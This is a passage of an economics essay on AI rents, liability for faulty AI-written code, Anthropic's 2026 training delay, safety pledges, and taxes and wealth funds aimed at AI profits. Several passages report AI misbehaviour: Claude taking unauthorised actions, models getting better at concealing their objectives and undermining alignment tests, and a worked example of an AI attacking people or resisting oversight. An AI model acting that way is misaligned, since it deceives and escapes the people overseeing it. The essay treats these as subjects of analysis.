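How a developer earns money also affects what it does about a program after delivery. Suppose that three years after the firm bought its paperwork program, someone could find a fault in the code that would let an outsider read customers' records. A leak would cost those customers and the firm $50,000.

A developer that charged a firm a flat $2,000 for the tokens used to write its code gains almost nothing by looking for a fault in that code, and may not even have a copy of it. The developer wants to sell the firm more tokens, but that gives it little reason to look if the firm would never learn which model wrote the faulty lines.

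A developer with a 10% royalty on the savings receives $3,000 a year and expects $6,000 more over the program's last two years. It would pay $1,000 to repair a fault that might otherwise make the firm stop using the program. But if it can't repair the fault, telling the firm costs the developer the $6,000, while the harm from keeping quiet falls on others. The developer would be better off financially hiding the fault unless it faced more than a 12% chance of having to pay the whole $50,000.

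Under the standard terms, a firm that buys AI output owns it and tends to bear the risk. The firm is the obvious party for its own customers to sue, because it chose to run the program, and it would have trouble recovering the money from the AI developer. Anthropic's terms cap damages at the firm's last 12 months of fees. Read literally, that cap could be zero for a program bought three years earlier. People outside the contract aren't bound by the cap, but they would probably have to show that the developer had been careless.

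Making the deployer responsible gives it a reason to check its own code, which a newer model could do for a small token bill. But when the same mistake appears in many programs, the developer can check for it more cheaply. If a model wrote the same faulty code for 1,000 firms and each has a 1% chance of a $50,000 leak, the total expected harm is $500,000. That would justify a $20,000 search for the pattern, but no single firm would pay $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $500. A developer liable for all 1,000 firms would do the search, and would probably raise its token price to cover the leaks it missed.

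Amodei wants to keep the existing rule that companies are liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and says complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone can't ensure safety.

### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic had already paused some training around the start of September, after Claude took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted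 the new delay.

By a rough estimate, the six-week delay might have cost Anthropic almost $800 million. Its third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week, so if the next model adds a tenth to that, each week of waiting would cost $130 million. In the testing model, a developer would wait six weeks at that price only if an accident would cost it about $58 billion, or about 4% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value at its offer price. A loss that large is plausible for a company whose customers trust it with their code and records, so Anthropic could have chosen the delay out of self-interest.

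The delay may also have been much cheaper. Anthropic continued its other research, and while computing is scarce it can use the freed capacity to serve customers. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway, which outsiders can't check. Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

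Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the rise added roughly $100 billion to its value, far more than any plausible estimate of the lost revenue. But rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption were also circulating that weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with safety.

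Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of pressure from investors who want new models quickly. The gap could also arise without investors, since waiting puts a developer behind its rivals unless they wait too.

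*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Swedish mathematician Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he suggests that Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

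Anthropic's motives are hard to infer from these choices, because a company that cared only about safety might make the same ones. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains why. Suppose the future has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if a less careful company does. Anthropic would then make things worse by stopping alone, whatever it thinks of the 20% risk. The argument depends entirely on those two numbers, and Anthropic's owners and staff have a financial incentive to believe that the first is higher.

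### Safety pledges and the risk of keeping them

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They say it is racing to build self-improving AI that it admits could escape human control, uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has quietly weakened its pledges. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #86*. Oliver Hart, the economist who developed the theory of residual control, also signed.

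AI companies can weaken their voluntary safety pledges. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the new version weakened the company's promise to halt work on new models if they outran its safety measures. Such a promise matters most when rents rise. A developer that expects to lose $20 million a week by waiting might sincerely promise 6.4 weeks of testing, then find that waiting costs $50 million a week and prefer 2.8 weeks. A binding pledge would hold it to 6.4 weeks, but the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc slowdowns.

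The signatories have a weaker case that Anthropic's conduct is only branding, because the company has given up income for some of its positions. It refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later labelled it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections. The refusal therefore cost Anthropic rent. It also complicates the case for government oversight,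 because the government punished a company for setting limits.

Anthropic told investors that one risk to its business is that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". On 12 November non-profit groups including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them developing more advanced models, and cited warnings from the companies' own leaders, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If such suits succeed, other companies may study their models' dangers less or publish less of what they find. Courts could reduce that effect by treating a published warning as evidence of care when the company acted on it.

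Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers harms only as costs to Anthropic. In the terms of the testing model, investors learn about the share of the harm that comes back to the company and little about the rest. Chakravorti, who keeps a register of 103 AI risks, gives the example of a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on an algorithm. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second statement covering risks to the public, since its status as a public benefit corporation already requires it to report on the people its work affects. This would help outsiders see the rest of the harm, though it wouldn't make Anthropic pay for it.

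### Models that stay inside the company

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety measures catch up. The pause applies to customers but not to the company's own use. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

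Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, but also removes many of the people who might notice a problem. A public model has millions of users who report faults, researchers who publish tests, and business customers who can switch to a competitor. An internal model that speeds up research or lowers computing costs earns its full return for the developer without any of these people. If delaying its use costs $50 million a week, and outsiders would struggle to trace an accident to it, the developer has less reason to test it than to test a public model, even though nobody else can test it.

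Anthropic warns that a model with hidden aims could weaken the tests meant to catch it, because its models write a large and growing part of the company's code and do some of its safety research. The company told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

Amodei's proposals address part of this. He wants the law to require a risk assessment when a company starts training or internally using a new frontier model, to let government block internal use that is too dangerous, and to place outside evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Lifland supports all these measures but expects disputes over which models to block, because the science of assessing risk is immature. The evaluators could also check the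 14-day wait, which otherwise depends on Anthropic's own judgement of which models advance the frontier and which projects count as capabilities research.

### How concentrated ownership could help

Large rents can pay for safety work. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. At a hypothetical $1 million a year each, 100 people would cost about 0.15% of its revenue. A developer with $50 million of revenue couldn't afford a tenth of that team. Anthropic loses more from the work those people would otherwise have done on better models, and only a company with a comfortable lead can easily accept that loss.

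Concentrated control can also protect a decision to wait. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of most votes whatever happens to their own shares, so investors can't replace them for delaying a release, though the same control would protect a reckless founder. A founder who owned 2% of the company and gave away 80% of that stake would personally lose only $80,000 for every $20 million of rent the company gave up by waiting.

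A few developers are easier to supervise than many. If each needed ten resident evaluators, five developers would need 50 people and 200 would need 2,000. People who can judge a frontier model's safety are scarce. Five companies can agree to slow down together more easily than 200. But they can also lobby together, and a small number of evaluators could come to depend on the companies they inspect.

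Rich companies can pay for the harm they cause, but a company worth $1 billion can pay for at most a tenth of a $10 billion accident. If it loses only $2 million a week by waiting, it would test for 6.4 weeks, whereas a company rich enough to pay in full would test for almost 16. Wealth stops helping when the accident is too large for anyone to pay for. Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nobody would be left to sue after the outcome that worries Amodei most, to which he has given a probability of between 10% and 25%.

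### Letting AI systems own property

An AI system could also own what it makes. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. They see this mainly as a way to protect people, because an AI system that owns nothing and that people can switch off at any time has little to lose by resisting.

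Some made-up numbers illustrate the argument. People and an AI system can each leave the other alone or try to disable it:

| | The AI leaves people alone | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave the AI alone** | 3 each | People 0, AI 5 |
| **People attack** | People 5, AI 0 | 1 each |

Suppose two sides each choose whether to attack the other. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both attack, each gets 1. A side that attacks a peaceful partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. Suppose instead that they can trade if they leave each other alone, that each gains 1 a year from trade, and that trade has a 90% chance of continuing from each year to the next. The expected gain from trade is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10. Leaving each other alone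 is then worth 13 to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 5. Trade requires enforceable contracts, which are worth little to a party that can't keep what it earns.

Owning property would also make an AI system answerable for its work. If the system owned the paperwork program and received part of the savings, a court could take that money when the program caused harm, so the system would have its own reason to check the code years later. But it would have an incentive to hide faults, as a developer who earns royalties does.

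Even with trade, peace isn't certain. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first, getting 1 instead of 0, so peace depends on each side already trusting the other. As AI improves, a system might also gain 15 from taking everything, and it would then no longer settle for 13. Economists can reply that people would always have something worth trading, since even a much better worker gains by leaving some tasks to others. That reply is weaker if people occupy land or use energy that the system could use more profitably itself.

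Ownership could also lead to the concentration of power that worries critics of the AI companies. An AI system has few living costs and could reinvest nearly everything it earned. At 10% a year, $1 million becomes about $117 million in 50 years, and it would not be divided among heirs. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would then have given AI systems the means to buy computing power, hire people and resist the oversight that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

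Another practical difficulty is that developers can retrain today's models. A developer could train a system to hand over its earnings willingly, or to buy computing only from the developer's own data centres. The system would own the program on paper while the developer received the income, and the system might have no money left to pay people harmed by the program.

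## Proposals to spread the returns

Taxes and public stakes, like property rights for AI systems, can miss their target. They have to reach whoever collects the rent, and they fail if that party can move the income abroad or relabel it in the accounts.

### Taxes on excess profits

In principle, a government can tax rent without discouraging useful work, because the recipient would have done the work for less. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, suggest using the corporate income tax for this. If companies can deduct depreciation and interest, the tax falls only on profits above an ordinary return. The likely sources of rent they list include monopoly profits in AI and datasets that nobody can replicate. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no part in the analysis.

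The main objection is that tax officials can't easily tell rent from the reward for taking a risk. Suppose a company spends $10 million on each of ten projects, and the only success brings in $110 million. A 25% tax on the successful project alone would take $25 million from a company that made $10 million overall. Letting the company deduct the nine failures in full solves this by cutting the tax to $2.5 million.

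Relabelling is harder to prevent. The firm with the paperwork program could sell it to a subsidiary in a low-tax country for the $2,000 it cost to build, then pay the subsidiary $30,000 a year to use it. The saving would disappear from the firm's taxable profit. Tax authorities can insist on a market price, but a program that a firm built for itself has none. The legal fees would make this pointless for a firm with one small program, but not for one with thousands, or for a model developer.

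### Taxes on tokens and computing

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that about three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, so the government loses revenue when AI replaces workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several American proposals to replace that revenue. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a charge per token. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10% surcharge on token bills to help displaced workers. Amodei has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use.

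These taxes are small compared with the loss they are meant to cover. Taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone in the average rich country. If the paperwork program replaced $30,000 of labour a year and the workers found no other jobs, the government would lose about $10,000 a year in tax revenue, while Weinberg's surcharge would bring in a one-time payment of $200.

Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's idea, argues that developers decide what counts as a token and could redesign their systems to count fewer. He adds that prices fall too fast for any fixed charge to stay sensible. The OECD found that prices for a given quality fell by 80% in just over two years. A fall of that size would turn a $1 charge on tokens that cost $25 from a 4% tax into a 20% tax. Setting the tax as a percentage of the bill would solve both problems.

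Friedman also warns that taxing American developers would favour foreign ones. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose charging the tax at the point of sale, so that it depends on where the customer is, not where the model runs. But a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines buys no tokens and would pay no tax.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumers' use of AI but not purchases by businesses, since a tax on a business's inputs raises costs at every later stage of production. They oppose taxes on computing, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. A computing tax would capture some rent during a shortage, when prices depend on what customers will pay and owners can't easily pass the tax on. Later it would discourage new data centres or send them abroad, and customers would pay more.

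### Two taxes on the $2,000 program

The table compares a 10% surcharge on tokens with a 25% profit tax, charged on income above cost. As before, it leaves out staff time, and it assumes that nobody relabels income. The profit tax is shown as a present value.

| Market | Token surcharge | Excess-profits tax |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers compete, and the firm keeps the saving | $200, paid by the firm | $27,900, paid by the firm |
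| One developer charges as much as a human programmer | $3,600, paid by the developer | $9,500 from the developer and $18,400 from the firm |
| The firm's rivals build the same program a year later | $200 per firm, paid mostly by customers | $6,300, paid by the firm |

The sole developer pays the surcharge because the firm would hire the $40,000 programmer if the total bill were any higher. In a competitive market, the surcharge raises a bill that contains almost no rent. The excess-profits tax falls on the rent and disappears when rivals catch up, but it requires the government to observe a saving that never appears as a sale. Under the exemption for businesses, the surcharge would be zero in every row.

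### A simulation of rent that leaves the country

Wossnig's June 2026 simulation tests which taxes would work in a country that imports its AI. It has 2,000 households, a firm, a government and the rest of the world, and every payment by one is income for another. Half the workers do routine work alongside robots, and the other half do office work alongside AI. Over time, machines take over about 95% of the routine tasks and 99% of the office tasks.

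Anyone can buy robots and servers, so competition pushes the return on them towards zero. The AI model belongs to a foreign company, which charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value added in office work, or about 13% of national output. The domestic firm deducts this fee from its taxable profit, so ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing.

| Policy | Revenue as a share of output | Share of the country's capital owned abroad at the end |
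|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee as it leaves, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

Foreign ownership grows because the AI company spends its fees on the country's shares. The company can avoid the levy by recording its fees in a low-tax country, but not by moving its servers abroad. With the levy and the tax on fees both in force, this avoidance cuts revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. If the AI company were domestic, the rent would stay in the country and the government could tax it through an ordinary wealth tax. Competition from open-weight models could eliminate the rent, leaving the government nothing to tax.

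Wossnig says the simulation assumes both the existence and the size of the rent. The quarter is illustrative and based on disputed estimates of how far prices exceed costs at large companies. It implies a rent far larger than any AI rent today. Gartner forecasts $1 trillion for AI software and services in 2026, which is under 1% of world output, and much of that covers costs. Varying the share from 10% to 40% changed the amounts but not which taxes worked best.

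The 69% depends even more on the basic version's assumption that the foreign company can't spend its fees on imports from the country and so has to buy assets there. When the company takes all its income as goods instead, its ownership falls to zero and the country's output drops by more than a quarter. The simulation also fixes the pace of automation in advance, rules out recessions and largely leaves out what consumers gain from cheaper goods. The tax it models on licence fees is well above what most tax treaties allow.

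Wossnig argues against token taxes, but the simulation does not include tokens, so it does not test that argument. The percentage surcharge at the point of sale that Irwin and colleagues suggest would be similar to the AI revenue levy that does well in the table.

A practical objection is that the United States treats such levies as discrimination against its companies and threatens tariffs. Canada and India have already dropped theirs. Wossnig replies that giving in costs a country more as the rent grows. But the levy also reduces output by about a fifth in a version where the AI company responds by supplying less.

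### Public stakes and wealth funds

A government that owns shares doesn't have to measure rent, because a shareholder gains from whatever profit the company makes. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, proposed by U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders in June 2026, would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund held 50%. The bill covers chip makers and data centre owners as well as developers of large models, so the fund would also share in compute owners' rents. Most deployers, including the firm with the paperwork program, would not have to issue any shares.

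Senator Sanders' proposed AI fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts its expected size at $7 trillion, which implies $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 per American. But the fund couldn't sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders acknowledged many AI companies aren't profitable. To pay the fund $350 billion, they would have to pay all their shareholders a total of $700 billion.

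Moving abroad to avoid the bill would be difficult, because a company would still count as American if its old shareholders kept a majority. Relabelling AI assets as part of another business would be easier. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate its AI business, and Google, for example, could try to leave its customer data and most profitable contracts in the part that the fund doesn't own.

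Investors' main objection is that the tax would also apply to shares issued later. Suppose a company worth $10 billion, half of it owned by the fund, sells $1 billion of new shares. It must also give the fund the same number of new shares for free, which costs the existing private owners $500 million. Developers that rely on investors would raise less money. Supporters could reply that companies can still grow on retained profits or loans, and that the first transfer of shares takes no cash out of the business. Legal scholars writing for the LPE Project, whose proposal Sanders adopted, also want the public to have a say inside the companies.

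A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares, with public safety and workers' welfare among its goals. At Anthropic, half the ordinary shares would bring little control, but the bill requires half of every class. Read literally, the bill would give the government a second Class F share and as many Class T shares as the trust holds, so each side could probably block the other. The bill also forbids the commission from coordinating competing companies, so it might not be able to make them all slow down together.

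Roll Call thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse in early January if it hasn't passed by then. But the idea has other supporters. President Trump said in June that the public could become "a partner" in AI companies, though *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism for this existed. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. It has also discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to a July article, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). At OpenAI's March valuation, that stake was worth about $43 billion. Paying out 5% of that sum each year would give each American about $6.

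Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions wealth funds and shared equity only as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework's two milder scenarios have unemployment at 5% and 10%. The actual rate was 4.3% at the time. Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the companies that have proposed a wealth fund, but Anthropic had said that its earlier list of ideas didn't necessarily reflect its own positions.

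Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owns shares loses money when it delays a release, but unlike private shareholders, it also answers to the people an accident would harm, so its stake need not make it careless about safety.

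### The windfall clause and other promises

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies voluntarily promise, before they are rich, to give away part of any extremely large profits. In its illustrative schedule, a company would give away none of its profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

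World output is roughly $120 trillion, so payments under the clause would begin at $120 billion of annual profit. In Peterson's reference case, OpenAI needs $330 billion of cash a year by year ten to justify its valuation. If all of that counted as profit, OpenAI would give away about $2.1 billion that year. Large payments are unlikely, so the clause costs companies little to sign but would also do little to spread rents of the size investors now expect.

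The objection is that a company rich enough to owe the money could avoid paying by keeping profits in an affiliate or spending them on more data centres. A contract could reduce this risk by covering the whole group of companies and naming beneficiaries who can sue. No leading developer appears to have signed such a clause, but Korinek and Lockwood recommend it as insurance that needs no new tax.

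OpenAI came closest with the cap it placed on investors' returns in 2019. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and its non-profit parent would receive the rest. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. At the March valuation, 26% would be worth about $220 billion, though share sales since the restructuring have probably reduced the percentage.

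The exchange leaves the foundation better off if OpenAI's total returns are relatively small and worse off if they are very large. Suppose the cap had given investors the first $1 trillion. If OpenAI returned $800 billion in all, the foundation would have received nothing under the cap but would now get $208 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI returned $3 trillion, the foundation would have received $2 trillion under the cap but would now get $780 billion, or more if it also receives the extra shares. The episode also supports the objection to the windfall clause, since OpenAI changed its promise before any payment was due.

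The pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their equity could be worth more than any windfall clause in the near future. If each founder owned 2% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, the gifts would total $168 billion. The pledge covers only the founders' shares, so cloud companies, other investors and deployers keep what they have. Donors usually choose who benefits, which gives them influence as well as credit. American donors also generally avoid capital gains tax on shares they give away, so part of the money would otherwise have gone to the government. The pledge's advantages are that it needs no legislation and that the founders can't recover money they have given away.

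### Changing the rules of ownership

Governments could also prevent some rents. If AI output has no copyright, rivals can copy it, so part of the deployer's rent goes to customers. A deployer can respond by keeping its code secret or claiming that people wrote it. The usual objection is that intellectual property rights give people an incentive to create, which matters for expensive projects but not for a $2,000 program.

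A compulsory licence lets others use a protected work or invention for a fee that the government sets. American law has had one for recorded songs since 1909. The drug in the earlier example needs $300 million of trials and would bring in $500 million with a patent but $100 million if anyone could copy it. If licence fees added $250 million, the company would run the trials, and patients would pay less than under a full patent. If the fees added only $150 million, the company wouldn't run the trials and patients wouldn't get the drug. The objection is that officials will sometimes set the fee too low. They could base it on recorded trial costs, with an allowance for failures, but a company can inflate its costs. It can also keep its manufacturing methods secret, because a patent licence doesn't cover them.

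Enough public computing capacity would reduce the rent that compute owners collect in a shortage, but present schemes are much too small. Qian and colleagues report that Beijing's city government offers AI companies 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year in computing subsidies, which would rent roughly 1.5 megawatts at CoreWeave's average price. In their model, computing subsidies help consumers only when the costs of computing and preparing data are already low. The subsidies can also raise the model developer's profit, so some of the public's money may go to the company whose rent it was meant to reduce. A government that builds its own data centres has a similar problem because it must buy chips at Nvidia's prices. But even a small public centre can serve researchers who would otherwise be outbid.

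Regulators could also limit the restrictions that developers place on how customers use outputs. If customers could train competing models on the outputs they buy, developers would lose some of their rent to rivals and, through lower prices, to deployers. Developers object that this would make their research costs harder to recover, though rivals would still have to pay for the outputs and their own training. Developers could respond by raising prices or showing customers less of the model's reasoning.

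A narrower rule would keep the bans on training rival models and remove only broader ones, like Anthropic's, that also cover other competing products. It would protect software companies when an AI developer enters their market, without making the model easier to copy.
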